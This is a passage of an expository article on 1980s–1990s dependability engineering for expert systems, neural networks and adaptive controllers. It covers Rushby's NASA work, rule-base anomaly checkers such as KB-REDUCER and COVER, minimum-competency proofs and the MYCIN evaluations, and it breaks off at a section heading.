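# Dependability of intelligent systems in the 1990s: fault tolerance, verification and assurance

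## Dependability engineering and the intelligent systems of the 1990s

A computer system is dependable if its users can justifiably trust the service it delivers. Dependability covers reliability (correct service continues), availability (correct service is ready when needed), safety, security and maintainability. Engineers developed methods for achieving it over several decades, for aircraft, satellites, nuclear plants, radiation therapy devices and other systems where a wrong output can kill people.

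In the 1980s and 1990s, dependability engineers faced new kinds of software. Expert systems drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists, neural networks learned from examples, planners worked out sequences of actions, and adaptive controllers retuned themselves while they ran. Some of this software was already used in industry. Ihara and Funabashi, in *Systems Approach to Computing Dependability In and Out of Hitachi*, describe subway trains in Sendai that ran on fuzzy logic (control rules with graded terms such as "slightly fast"), a neural network in steel rolling mills, and in-house trials of rule-based software for nuclear plant control. Most dependability methods start from a statement of what the system should do and assume that the system does not change after engineers have checked it. Expert systems often lacked such a statement, and systems that learn also put in doubt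 the assumption that the system stays the same.

### From fault to failure

The first electronic computers had such unreliable parts that their builders ran calculations twice and compared the results, or three times and took a vote. A theory of fault tolerance grew out of these techniques. In 1980 a joint committee of the IEEE Computer Society and the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), whose Working Group 10.4 dealt with dependable computing, set out to agree on its terms. Jean-Claude Laprie, of the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, wrote a synthesis in 1985 and led the work on a 1992 book that gave the vocabulary in five languages. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, later restated the vocabulary compactly.

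The main terms in dependability engineering are failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

For example, a program monitors the oil temperature of an aircraft engine and should light a warning lamp above 120 degrees, but the programmer typed 210. The wrong number is a fault. It stays dormant while the oil is at or below 120 degrees, because the program then does what a correct one would do. When the oil reaches 150 degrees, the program stores "normal" in its memory, which is an error. The system fails when the program updates the cockpit and the lamp stays dark. For the aircraft as a whole, the dark lamp is a new fault, and the chain from fault to error to failure begins again when the pilot, seeing no warning, does not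 throttle back.

Many errors never cause a failure. If a separate sensor lights the same lamp, the wrong value in memory does no harm. A fault is defined as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. The definition is qualified because one can always look for an earlier cause, such as why the programmer mistyped or why nobody noticed, and the fault is the cause at which the investigators stop.

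There are four means of getting dependability, and all four apply to the lamp:

- Fault prevention keeps the wrong number out in the first place, for instance through a rule that programmers copy every threshold from one approved table.
- Fault tolerance delivers correct service although the fault is there. The system detects an error and recovers, by going back to a saved state, by using redundant information to correct the damage, or by moving on to a new state that is free of errors.
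- Fault removal finds the number and corrects it, and then repeats the checks in case the correction did damage of its own.
- Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they will do: how often the oil passes 120 degrees in real flights, and what follows if the lamp stays dark.

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues group fault prevention with fault tolerance as ways to make a system trustworthy, and fault removal with fault forecasting as ways to justify the belief that it is. The choice of tolerance method depends largely on which faults the designers expect. If three computers run the same program, two can outvote a third with a broken chip, but voting will not catch a wrong value in the program, such as 210, because all three contain it. Only separately designed versions of the program offer a defence against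 that kind of fault.

Now suppose that the programmer copied 210 correctly from a specification that was wrong. The program meets its specification, but the engine still overheats without a warning. Engineers therefore separate verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. The software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Gilstrap repeats both questions in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*. Verification catches the typing mistake, but catching the bad specification takes validation, such as a trial on a real engine.

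The vocabulary spread unevenly. Ihara and Funabashi recall that Japanese industry and universities did not accept "dependability" in place of "reliability" until the late 1990s. In 2015, two key aerospace standards for safety assessment still used terms inconsistent with Laprie's. An engineer pointed this out on a mailing list, and Ladkin (2015) readily agreed in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*.

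### Rules, networks, planners and controllers

An expert system has two main parts, a rule base and an inference engine, which is the program that applies the rules. A toy rule base for the same aircraft engine might hold these three:

1. If the oil temperature is above 120 and the oil pressure is below 30, then the oil is leaking.
2. If the oil is leaking, then advise the pilot to shut the engine down.
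3. If the oil temperature is above 120 and the throttle is fully open, then advise the pilot to ease the throttle.

The inference engine compares the conditions of each rule with the facts it holds. With a temperature of 150 and a pressure of 25, both conditions of rule 1 are true, so the rule can "fire", which adds "the oil is leaking" to the engine's facts. That new fact satisfies rule 2, which fires and produces the advice. If the throttle is also fully open, rules 1 and 3 match at the same time, and the engine needs a policy, usually called conflict resolution, for choosing between them.

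A feedforward network does a similar job with no readable rules at all. It passes its inputs $x_i$ through a layer of hidden units $h_j$ to an output $y$:

$$h_j=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j\Big),\qquad y=\sigma\Big(\sum_j v_jh_j+c\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose temperature and pressure, rescaled to that range, are 0.9 and 0.2. A hidden unit with weights 4 and −4 and constant −1 gets a sum of 1.8 and outputs 0.86. A second, with weights −2 and 3 and no constant, gets a sum of −1.2 and outputs 0.23. An output unit with weights 3 and −2 and constant −1 turns these two values into 0.75, a fairly strong indication of a leak.

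Training sets the weights. Suppose mechanics did find a leak in this case, so the target $t$ is 1. The network's error is $E=\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, and the chain rule gives the rate at which $E$ changes with each weight. For the output weight of 3, that rate is $(y-t)\,y(1-y)\,h_1$, or about −0.04. The training program moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces $E$, here from 3 to about 3.02 with a step size of 0.5. It does the same for all the other weights, then goes on to the next example. After many thousands of steps the network may classify engines well, but the only specification of what it should do is the examples, which cover only the cases that someone happened to collect. *Reliability and fault tolerance issues in intelligent computing systems* (Johnson, 1990) is an early overview that applies the standard concepts of fault tolerance to neural networks.

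A planner starts from a description of the present state, a goal, and a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. To photograph an asteroid, for example, a spacecraft needs its camera warm and pointing the right way; one action warms the camera and another turns the craft. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. The number of possible sequences grows so fast that practical planners rely on heuristics, rules of thumb about which sequences to try first.

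An adaptive controller is closer to an autopilot than to an adviser. An ordinary autopilot measures how far the nose of the aircraft is from the desired angle and moves the elevator by that deviation times a fixed number, the gain. An adaptive controller changes the gain in flight. If ice or damage makes the aircraft respond sluggishly, a second loop raises the gain. Engineers can check the controller at any gain before take-off, but it will set the gain it actually uses later, perhaps in conditions that no test included. Much later, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie called for verification during operation to complement the checks before deployment, although he was writing about large, constantly changing computer networks.

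### Why the usual methods did not fit

In the late 1980s NASA's Langley Research Center was interested in "intelligent cockpit aids" for airliners. These would include expert systems to diagnose faults and planning assistants to advise on fuel and thrust, but none existed yet. The centre paid John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, to find out whether ordinary software quality assurance would work for such programs. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, Rushby (1988) considered only expert systems and, to a lesser degree, planners, and concluded that there was little in them to which the usual methods could be applied.

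The most serious problem was with requirements. People can recognize a failure only if someone has specified what correct service is. Rushby pointed out that without this specification, failures of AI software in the field could go unnoticed, because almost any diagnosis looks reasonable when the program prints it and can be checked only by performing an autopsy or stripping down the engine. A 1987 conference paper by Green and Keyes, which Rushby quotes at length, described requirements that changed from week to week or that nobody recorded, and customers who did not fully understand their own needs.

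In *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert surveyed 70 people, nearly all of them developers, about expert systems that mostly did diagnosis in aerospace. They found that 52% of the systems had no documented requirements. Of all the systems, 70% were already operational, so the lack of requirements was not confined to prototypes. The distinction between prototype and product was also unclear, as one respondent had "just a prototype" with many users.

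The way people built these systems made matters worse. They ran a prototype on some cases, noticed one that it got wrong, and added a rule. The computer scientist David Parnas had complained that this usually yields a program whose behaviour is poorly understood and hard to predict. The process also has no natural end, because without a stated objective the builders cannot tell when they have finished. The rules came from interviews with experts, and Rushby cites psychological evidence that people often cannot report accurately how they reach their judgments.

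Rule-based systems could also be unstable. Testers run a program on some cases and extrapolate to the rest, which works only if similar inputs give similar outputs. In a rule-based system they may not. If the inference engine applies the first matching rule in the list of three oil rules and stops at the first piece of advice, then at a pressure of 29 and full throttle the pilot is told to "shut the engine down", and at 31 to "ease the throttle". There is a reason for that jump, but moving rule 3 to the top of the list, without changing its wording, changes the advice at 29 as well. Rushby warned that even extraneous material in the rule base could affect which rule was chosen. The survey offers weak reassurance on a related point. In it, 77% of respondents said that changes to their systems only occasionally caused unexpected behaviour, but they were developers describing their own work,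 and their answers concerned changes to the program, whereas Rushby was worried about small changes in its input.

Even the inference engine could be wrong. Rushby's example is Prolog, a programming language in which one writes facts and rules in logic and the interpreter derives the consequences. To apply a rule, the interpreter matches patterns by filling in variables, and a sound interpreter must reject any match that would make a variable contain itself. This "occurs check" takes time, and Rushby wrote that Prolog interpreters always omitted it. For example, a program might contain only the fact that every number is less than its successor, written `less(X, s(X))`, where `s(X)` means the number after X. If a user asks whether some number is less than itself, `less(Y, Y)`, an interpreter without the check sets X equal to Y, then sets Y equal to `s(Y)`, and answers yes. The answer is false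 even though the program's only fact is true, so inspecting the facts would not have revealed the fault.

Green and Keyes found a vicious circle in which nobody required verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody had done it because nobody required it.

Some organisations tried to break the circle through mandates. Gilstrap, who worked on the expert-system methodology of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, argued that verification and validation are by definition impossible without requirements, and announced that the methodology would make written requirements mandatory for highly critical projects. Developers were to write them late, once prototypes had settled the main uncertainties. For the tests themselves, Gilstrap offered only guidelines, saying there was too little experience to set standards.

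Rushby thought that much of the difficulty did not come from AI as such. Most of the code in an AI system is conventional (input and output, the inference engine itself), and he thought the absence of written requirements and systematic testing was largely a matter of culture. He wrote that prototyping can be a good way to discover requirements, but that this is no reason to ship the prototype. Kelley and colleagues examined the question for the planned space station Freedom, condensing its rules for software verification and validation into 50 distinct requirements. Twenty-seven applied to expert systems and conventional software alike, and existing processes could meet another seven. The remaining sixteen were uniquely difficult or impossible for expert systems, and more than half of those were due to the cyclic style of development and the lack of detailed system requirements. These results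 support Rushby reasonably well, but they don't show whether the developers could have written better requirements had they tried. Some of those in the survey thought that imposing the conventional process would be disastrous.

### How badly may it perform?

Rushby proposed dividing the requirements of an AI system into service requirements and competency requirements. Service requirements cover everything unrelated to expertise, such as input and output formats, processing speed and the explanations the system must offer. Developers can state these as exactly as they would for any other program, and test them in the same way. Competency requirements cover the expertise and may have to stay vague, such as "diagnose faults in this machine as well as the factory's experts do".

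He then split competency again, into desired competency, which is how well the system should perform, and minimum competency, which is the worst performance allowed. He thought the minimum might be defined precisely even where the desired level could not be defined.

His example is the Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS), an expert system from SRI that planned how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. The goal is a near-optimal load, but an optimal load is hard to define, and it is even harder to tell whether a given plan could be improved. Some plans, however, are clearly unacceptable. If the crew drops equipment by parachute, heavy items move inside the aircraft before they leave it, and the aircraft must stay in balance throughout. This gives a precise minimum competency requirement, that the aerodynamic trim stay within stated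 limits at every stage of unloading.

A separate program can check this, because the centre of gravity is only a weighted average of positions, $\sum m_i x_i / \sum m_i$. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 40-tonne aircraft balances at position 0 and carries a 10-tonne tank 2 metres behind that point and a 5-tonne truck 4 metres in front of it. The tank contributes +20 to the sum and the truck −20, so the loaded aircraft balances at 0. Once the tank is unloaded, the centre of gravity is 0.44 metres forward of that point. If the limit is 1 metre either way, both positions are safe. But to unload the tank, the crew has to roll it to a door 12 metres back, which puts the centre of gravity 100/55, or 1.8 metres, behind the balance point. The checker therefore rejects the plan. To do so, it needs no definition of a good load and none of the rules that AALPS used to produce the plan.

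Rushby expected guarantees of this kind to matter more for acceptance than demonstrations of skill. Once the minimum was defined precisely, engineers could again use many of their established methods, including systematic testing, fault tolerance and mathematical proof.

The idea has limits. An empty aircraft passes the test. The checker also relies on the weights in the cargo list, so it cannot detect a wrong entry for the tank or the truck. Rushby claimed only that minimum requirements can sometimes be made precise, particularly for systems that optimise something. Diagnostic systems are harder to check. "Never advise the pilot to shut down the only engine still running" is a good minimum requirement for the oil adviser, and a few lines of code could enforce it. Passengers would care about "Never miss a dangerous leak", but no simple program can check that on the spot, because it would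 have to solve the whole diagnostic problem itself.

For these cases Rushby wanted the rules to be based on an understanding of the problem. He compared if-then rules to assembly language, the low-level notation early programmers used, because both run efficiently but are very hard to examine. For critical tasks he wanted engineers to build an explicit causal model first, in this case of how oil, heat and pressure interact in the engine, and then derive the rules from it or check the rules against it. Where nobody had such a model, he recommended not using rule-based expert systems for critical applications at all. He answered the objection that human experts often have no explicit model either by saying that people also bring common sense to a problem, and that society tolerates more fallibility in people than in machines. He accepted the consequence that the software with the most stringent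 requirements "should exhibit the least 'AI-like' behavior."

His advice on models is of limited help with a neural network, whose weights are learned from examples rather than derived from an engineer's account of the engine. Minimum competency carries over better because it constrains outputs regardless of how they were produced. A program that computes the centre of gravity can check a plan from a rule base, a neural network or a quartermaster equally well. If the planner keeps learning in service, the program has to check every plan, because earlier test results came from a system that has since changed.

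## Searching a rule base for contradictions and gaps

Engineers can check an expert system's rules against one another even without written requirements. If two rules give opposite advice in the same situation, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the system is for. From 1982, several groups wrote programs that look for such patterns in a rule base without running it. Each pattern is an anomaly, meaning it suggests an error but does not prove one.

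Words such as "redundant" and "conflicting" meant different things in different early tools. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) used logic to define four classes of anomaly, and compared five tools, including their own, in terms of these classes in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*.

### Four classes of anomaly

A checking tool needs a list of the inputs, which are the facts that a user or sensor may supply, and a list of the final conclusions that the system reports. It also needs human experts to list the things that cannot be true together, such as "male" and "pregnant". Let $R$ be the rule base, $E$ any set of inputs that could occur together, and $\mathrm{Out}(R,E)$ the final conclusions that the rules derive from $E$. The four classes are then:

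- Redundancy: removing some rule $r$ never changes the final conclusions, so $\mathrm{Out}(R,E)=\mathrm{Out}(R\setminus\{r\},E)$ for every $E$.
- Ambivalence: from some $E$ the rules derive things that cannot be true together, such as $q$ and $\neg q$ (not $q$).
- Circularity: a chain of rules leads back to its own starting point, as $p\to q$ and $q\to p$ do.
- Deficiency: for some $E$ the rules derive no final conclusion at all, so $\mathrm{Out}(R,E)=\varnothing$.

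A new version of the oil adviser, with six rules, contains an example of each. The sign ∧ means "and".

1. oil hot ∧ pressure low → leak
2. leak → shut down
3. oil hot ∧ pressure low ∧ taking off → leak
4. taking off → keep running
5. pressure low → pump worn
6. pump worn → pressure low

The final conclusions are "shut down", "keep running" and "pump worn", and the first two cannot both hold. The inputs are hot oil, low pressure and take-off. A mechanic who has inspected the pump can also enter "pump worn" as an input.

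Rule 3 is redundant, because rule 1 already infers a leak whenever rule 3 would. But rule 3 may have been meant to cover leaks at take-off with normal pressure, and someone may have copied a condition too many from rule 1. The redundancy would then be a symptom of missing knowledge, and an engineer who deleted the rule would remove the only trace of that knowledge.

The contradiction takes more steps to find. If the oil is hot and the pressure is low during take-off, rules 1 and 2 lead to "shut down" and rule 4 leads to "keep running". Rules 5 and 6 form a loop, though each is sensible by itself, since rule 6 lets the mechanic's report stand in for a missing pressure reading. The gap appears when the oil is hot, the pressure is normal and the aircraft is in level flight, because no rule produces a conclusion. The definition of deficiency also covers a healthy engine, for which no rule produces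 a conclusion either, even though the pilot wants none in that case.

### Comparing rules in pairs

The oldest of the five tools checked the rules of ONCOCIN, an expert system at Stanford University that advised doctors on cancer chemotherapy. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, who described the tool in 1982, had it sort the rules by the item they draw conclusions about and lay out each group as a table. For the advice to the pilot, the table looks like this, with a dash where a rule ignores a condition:

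| Rule | Leak | Taking off | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | – | shut down |
| 4 | – | yes | keep running |

The program compares every row with every other, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ rules. It then checks all combinations of values and reports those that no row covers, in this example "no leak, not taking off". With $p$ columns of $m$ possible values each, there are $m^p$ combinations, so this check works only on small tables. ONCOCIN's designers had already divided its rules into contexts, which kept the tables small. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases in which over 90% of the rules would have ended up in a single table.

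Lockheed's CHECK, from the mid-1980s, also compares rules in pairs. It records whether their conditions are the same, different or in conflict, or whether one set contains the other, and then does the same for their conclusions. Rules 1 and 3 have the same conclusion, and rule 3's conditions include all of rule 1's, so CHECK reports that rule 1 makes rule 3 unnecessary. Another table lists, for each rule, the other rules whose conditions include its conclusion. CHECK follows these entries to find the loop between rules 5 and 6.

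Neither program reports the contradiction. CHECK detects a conflict only between rules with identical conditions, and the ONCOCIN checker only where one rule's conditions include the other's. Rules 2 and 4 meet neither test because their conditions, "leak" and "taking off", are different. The programs could not treat every such pair as a conflict, because many pairs of conditions never occur together. A tool has to trace both conditions back to the inputs to find out whether a leak and a take-off can coincide.

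### Tracing conclusions back to inputs

KB-REDUCER, which Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, traces them by computing a label for every conclusion. A label lists the smallest sets of inputs from which the rules derive that conclusion. The program starts with rules whose conditions are all inputs and works upwards, which is impossible if the rules form a loop. For the oil adviser, it would therefore report the loop and stop. Suppose the engineer removes rule 6 and runs KB-REDUCER again.

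Rule 1 gives "leak" the label {hot, low}. Rule 3 would add {hot, low, taking off}, but the program drops this set because it contains {hot, low}. Since rule 3 adds nothing to any label, the program reports it as redundant. Rule 2 passes {hot, low} on to "shut down", while rule 4 gives "keep running" the label {taking off}. These two conclusions cannot both hold, so the program combines their labels into {hot, low, taking off}. Nobody has declared that combination impossible, so the program reports a potential contradiction, the fault that both pairwise checkers missed.

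The engineer still has to interpret the report. If the rules are $a\to b$, $b\to c$ and $a\to c$, KB-REDUCER lists both the second and the third as redundant, because either can be deleted on its own, but deleting both would leave no rule that concludes $c$.

Labels can become very large. Suppose a warning requires ten conditions to hold at once, and any one of three sensors can establish each condition. This takes 30 rules for the sensors and one for the warning. The warning's label, however, contains $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sets, one for every way of choosing a sensor for each condition. Each further condition adds only three sensor rules but triples the number of sets.

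A set may require each of $n$ inputs to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so in the worst case the program has to generate $3^n$ sets, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg argued that this would rarely happen, because someone would have to write rules that distinguish all those cases. The sensor example weakens this argument, as 31 short rules are enough to produce tens of thousands of sets. His measurements are more reassuring, since KB-REDUCER checked a base of 570 rules in ten hours of processor time and generated only 35,000 sets.

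KB-REDUCER did not check for gaps. Preece's group at Concordia University in Montreal added that check in COVER, which computes much the same labels but works backwards from conclusions that the user selects. To avoid trying every combination of inputs, COVER considers only inputs that existing rules connect. It also tries small combinations first, and when one leads to no conclusion, it skips every larger combination that contains it. On a base of 144 rules with 49 parameters of three values each, COVER generated about 11,000 combinations, where the ONCOCIN method would have needed $3^{49}$, or $2.4\times10^{23}$.

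COVER's shortcuts can make it miss some gaps. If no rule connects engine vibration with oil temperature, COVER may never detect that a rule about both is missing, and connections that nobody thought of are a likely kind of missing knowledge. Preece and colleagues write that the shortcuts never lose a missing case, but a page later they concede this exception.

The remaining tool, Lockheed's EVA, used a theorem prover. To test whether a rule was redundant, EVA removed it, assumed its conditions were true and tried to prove its conclusion from the other rules. To look for contradictions, it tried to prove two incompatible conclusions at once and noted which inputs it had to assume to do so. Preece and colleagues could not judge how well this worked on large systems, because Lockheed's papers contained only toy examples.

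Theorem provers can also handle numbers, which matters because gaps often lie at a boundary. In an example published by Bellman and Walter, one set of rules gave a variable its value if a condition $A$ was true, and another set did so if $A$ was false. The rules for false $A$ covered readings above 20, readings above 6 and up to 20, and readings below 6. Bellman and Walter needed several pages of algebra to show that something was missing. Rushby gave the same rules to a theorem prover, which failed to prove that they covered every case, because no rule applied to a reading of exactly 6 when $A$ was false. When he changed "below 6" to "at most 6", the prover completed the proof in a couple of seconds. Solvers descended from such provers now routinely do this kind of check on hardware and software.

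### What COVER found

In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five expert systems that other people had built or that served as demonstrations. Three were in everyday use. The developers had tested all five, mostly by running many cases, and had delivered them to users. In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece later gave figures for four of them. The sizes count rules and comparable objects, and the anomalies are totals over the four classes.

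| System | Purpose | Size | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | diagnosing faults in an astronaut's backpack, for NASA | 170 | 10 |
| TAPES | recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 25 |
| DISPLAN | planning care for patients of the UK health service | 405 | 66 |
| DMS1 | diagnosing telephone equipment faults, for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 17 |

The largest system had the fewest anomalies for its size and DISPLAN the most. DISPLAN was the only one of the original five systems that used variables extensively. Preece and Shinghal suspected a connection, since a rule about "any category of assessment" can apply to cases its author did not foresee. One DISPLAN rule concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home. Another declared every category of home assessment "irrelevant" for homeless patients. Because "going home" was one of those categories, the system derived both "no" and "irrelevant"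 for an item that could have only one value.

Another DISPLAN anomaly arose during maintenance, when the developers introduced a general concept of irrelevant assessments but left in place an old rule that did the same job for lucid patients. A redundant rule like this is harmless until someone changes the new rules and forgets to update the old one.

Preece and Shinghal found that the anomalies frequently corresponded to real errors, which the developers then corrected. They identified three kinds of anomaly that were not errors. Some rules deliberately duplicated part of another rule, to serve as defaults when a more specific rule did not apply. Some loops were also deliberate, and many missing rules concerned situations that required no action. In DMS1, for instance, COVER reported a missing rule for the case in which the technician has replaced a fuse that had not blown.

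The fastest checks were the most useful. They look for missing connections, such as a condition that no input or rule can establish or a conclusion that nothing uses, and the cause may be just a misspelt word. Their running time grows in proportion to the number of rules, and most of the anomalies they reported were errors. Tracing every chain of rules took hours on DMS1 but only minutes on the other systems, because chains in all five were short. Preece and Shinghal therefore doubted that much more research into faster algorithms was worthwhile.

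These results are a fair argument for running a checker, because developers had already tested these systems and missed the errors. They do not show what share of all errors a checker finds. Preece and Shinghal did not claim that the five systems were representative, and they did not compare COVER with other methods here, although other groups ran experiments comparing static checking with testing.

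### The astronaut's backpack

The first system in the table was for NASA's manned maneuvering unit, a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside the spacecraft. It had two sets of control electronics, side A and side B. If one failed, the astronaut had to work out which one and switch to the other by hand. A NASA project built a prototype expert system in the rule language CLIPS to automate this. In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery* (1990), Rushby and his colleague Judith Crow used the prototype to try out methods he had proposed two years earlier.

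The program compares each command with the thrusters that the electronics switch on. For one direction of pitch, for instance, two thrusters on side A should fire and none on side B. If the electronics do anything else, the program treats them as failed, tests both sides in backup mode and switches control to a side that works. If neither side works, it requests help.

Of the 104 rules, 73 encoded which thrusters belonged to which command, 14 dealt with recovery, 7 with tanks and thrusters, and 10 with printing and demonstration. The program was a lookup table and a fixed procedure, written in a language that people associated with expert systems. Rushby and Crow concluded that it was not AI software in any meaningful sense, because it did no searching and used no rules of thumb. They suspected that other "expert systems" at NASA were similar.

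Their analysis found errors, and COVER later found one in a rule that was supposed to detect when the automatic attitude hold, which keeps the astronaut from rotating unintentionally, had failed to correct a roll. The rule required the attitude hold to be off and the gyroscope to be on. The users had given COVER a constraint that ruled out this combination, so the rule could never fire. It should have required the attitude hold to be on. Lockheed's group tried its tools on the same prototype and described the results in *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems*.

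Rushby and Crow also noticed that the program relied on sides A and B exchanging information about their condition, although the two sides apparently did not do so in the real backpack. No comparison of rules could have revealed this, because the rules could be consistent with one another and still describe the backpack incorrectly.

Anomaly checkers therefore reveal little about whether the rules are true. Rushby went further and saw their successes as a bad sign, because if tools this crude found problems, many deeper ones might remain. As evidence, he cited Pearce's study of two expert systems for diagnosing a satellite's power supply. Specialists had written the first by hand, and a tool comparable to CHECK found seven problems in its 110 rules. In a simulation, the system correctly diagnosed 10 out of 14 failures. A program had generated the second system from a model of the power supply.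 Its 75 rules triggered no warnings, and it diagnosed all 14 failures and took half as long to develop.

The comparison supports Rushby's advice to start from a causal model, but it is not conclusive because it covers only one pair of systems and 14 failures. An expert on satellites can also judge a causal model of the power supply much more easily than 75 rules. The model could still be wrong, as the NASA team's understanding of the backpack was.

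### What does a rule mean?

Checkers usually treat a rule as a statement in logic, but in many rule languages it is closer to a command. The rules $p\to q$ and $p\to\neg q$ are consistent as statements, because both are true whenever $p$ is false, but as rules they conflict as soon as someone enters $p$. Rushby complained in 1988 that none of the checkers he reviewed had a formal definition of consistency, and he blamed the lack of a clear semantics, a precise account of what a set of rules means.

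Preece and Shinghal rejected this criticism. They wrote that the early papers had been vague, but that the checks in them were straightforward to restate in exact terms. Their definition of ambivalence does solve the problem with $p$ and $q$, because it requires only that some possible input leads to a contradiction. However, the definition assumes that the rules work without certainty factors (numbers for how strongly a conclusion follows) and that new facts never cancel earlier conclusions.

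Working systems often broke such conditions. In DMS1, one rule applied when four warning lamps were lit, and another recommended a different repair when three of those four were lit. With all four lit, both rules matched. The system still gave the right advice because its inference engine tried rules in the order they appeared, and the developers had put the more specific rule first. COVER did not take rule order into account, so it reported the pair. The developers could have made the second rule require that the fourth lamp was off, but they chose not to because this would have made the rules more complicated.

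CLIPS programs can also delete facts. The backpack program tracked its progress with about ten state variables, which its rules set and cleared. Rushby and Crow held that nobody could understand those rules without knowing how the inference engine chose among them. Their view contradicted the frequent claim that people can read an expert system's rule base as a plain list of what the experts know.

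Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, still called the lack of a suitable semantics a major gap. In the rule languages they consider, a rule that concludes $\neg d$ removes $d$ from the system's memory. If one rule concludes $d$ and another $\neg d$, no contradiction is visible, and whether $d$ remains at the end depends on which rule fires last. Consistency can also be temporary. In one of their examples, five rules are consistent while the memory holds two facts but contradict each other when a third is added. Engineers therefore have to check the rules against every set of facts that could legitimately occur, and these sets may change over the years. For rules in full first-order logic, which allows variables and functions, no algorithm can find every inconsistency.

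Zhang and Luqi quoted an earlier judgment that giving existing rule languages an exact semantics was "a hopeless task". They settled for an approximate semantics, treating the rules as logical statements, and knew that it might be too conservative.

### Proving that nothing goes badly wrong

If engineers have a semantics for their rules, they can try to prove properties of those rules. Rushby thought it might be possible to prove that an expert system meets a minimum competency requirement, though he did not expect a proof that it always gives good answers. He showed how to do this with a toy expert system for bagging groceries, taken from a textbook.

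He supposed that a bag breaks at 30 pounds and counts as full when it contains 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones. Large items weigh at most 4 pounds, and the others at most 2. Each size has a rule that adds an item of that size to a bag that is not yet full. Large and medium items may go only into a bag that is empty or already contains items of the same size, while small items may go into any bag with room.

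The proof works by induction. An empty bag is safe, so if no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one, every bag will be safe. The rule for large items adds one to at most five others, for a maximum of $6\times4=24$ pounds. The rule for medium items can reach $12\times2=24$ pounds. The rule for small items fails because the bag does not count as full until it contains 24 of them. Fourteen may weigh 28 pounds, and the rule can then add a fifteenth and break the bag.

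The faulty rule neither contradicts nor duplicates anything, so it is in none of the four anomaly classes. Testing might well have found it, but could not have shown that the other two rules were safe, because even with six products and at most 100 items per customer there are about $8\times10^{77}$ possible orders. The proof covers them all in a few lines, provided the stated weights are right and no other rule puts anything into a bag.

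Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) then tried to work out what engineers should prove about expert systems in general. They identified two forms of specification, constraint satisfaction and model inversion. Under constraint satisfaction, any answer that meets the stated constraints is correct. This form suits planning and design programs, such as the one that loads transport aircraft. Model inversion suits diagnosis. It uses a model that leads from causes to effects, and a correct diagnosis is a cause that would produce the observed effects. Rushby and Whitehurst also formally defined consistency and introduced an approximate semantics, both for rules read as statements and for rules read as commands.

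Both forms require someone to write down the constraints or the model first, which developers of expert systems had mostly not done. Other researchers worked on methods of proof. Gamble, Roman and colleagues (1991), in *Applying Formal Verification Methods to Pure Rule-Based Programs*, proposed a logic for proving that a rule-based program meets a formal specification. At SRI, *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems* described the rules, the rule language and the subject matter in one logical theory. To find out whether a system always stops, or whether its rules are consistent, the SRI researchers stated the property as a conjecture and tried to prove it.

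They found that a series of such attempts could produce a specification, even where none had existed. Engineers could then use it to rebuild the system as conventional software. Rushby and Crow had already tried something similar with the backpack program, which they rewrote in BASIC.

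## Testing expert systems against human experts and known cases

A rule base can pass every check for contradictions and gaps and still recommend the wrong drug. To find such errors, someone has to run the system on cases and judge its answers. Where no specification defined a right answer, human experts usually judged the answers. A well-documented example is MYCIN, a rule-based Stanford University program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Its developers formally evaluated it three times in the 1970s and learned nearly as much about the judges as about the program.

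### What counts as a right answer

MYCIN's developers compared its advice with what experts recommended on the same information. *The Problem of Evaluation*, an account of all three studies by members of the project, explains why they did not use laboratory results or patient recovery as the standard. A laboratory often identifies the bacteria in the end, but MYCIN might recommend drugs against the four most likely bacteria and the laboratory might then find a fifth, so rare that no expert expected it. The advice would still have been reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. Recovery is not a good standard either, because some patients die despite the best treatment and others get better on the wrong antibiotic. The developers accepted that their method counted MYCIN as correct whenever it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

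In the first study, from 1974, five Stanford specialists reviewed 15 cases of bacteria in the blood and approved just under 75% of the system's advice. The developers had hoped for at least 90% before any clinical use. They refined the rules and recruited ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, for a second study, but the approval rate was again about 75%. Some of the judges took more than a year to return their forms.

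Both studies had the same two weaknesses. The judges knew the advice came from a computer and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague's advice. One objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Also, nobody had measured how a human specialist would have scored, so the developers could not tell whether 75% was poor.

### Ten patients, ten prescribers, eight judges

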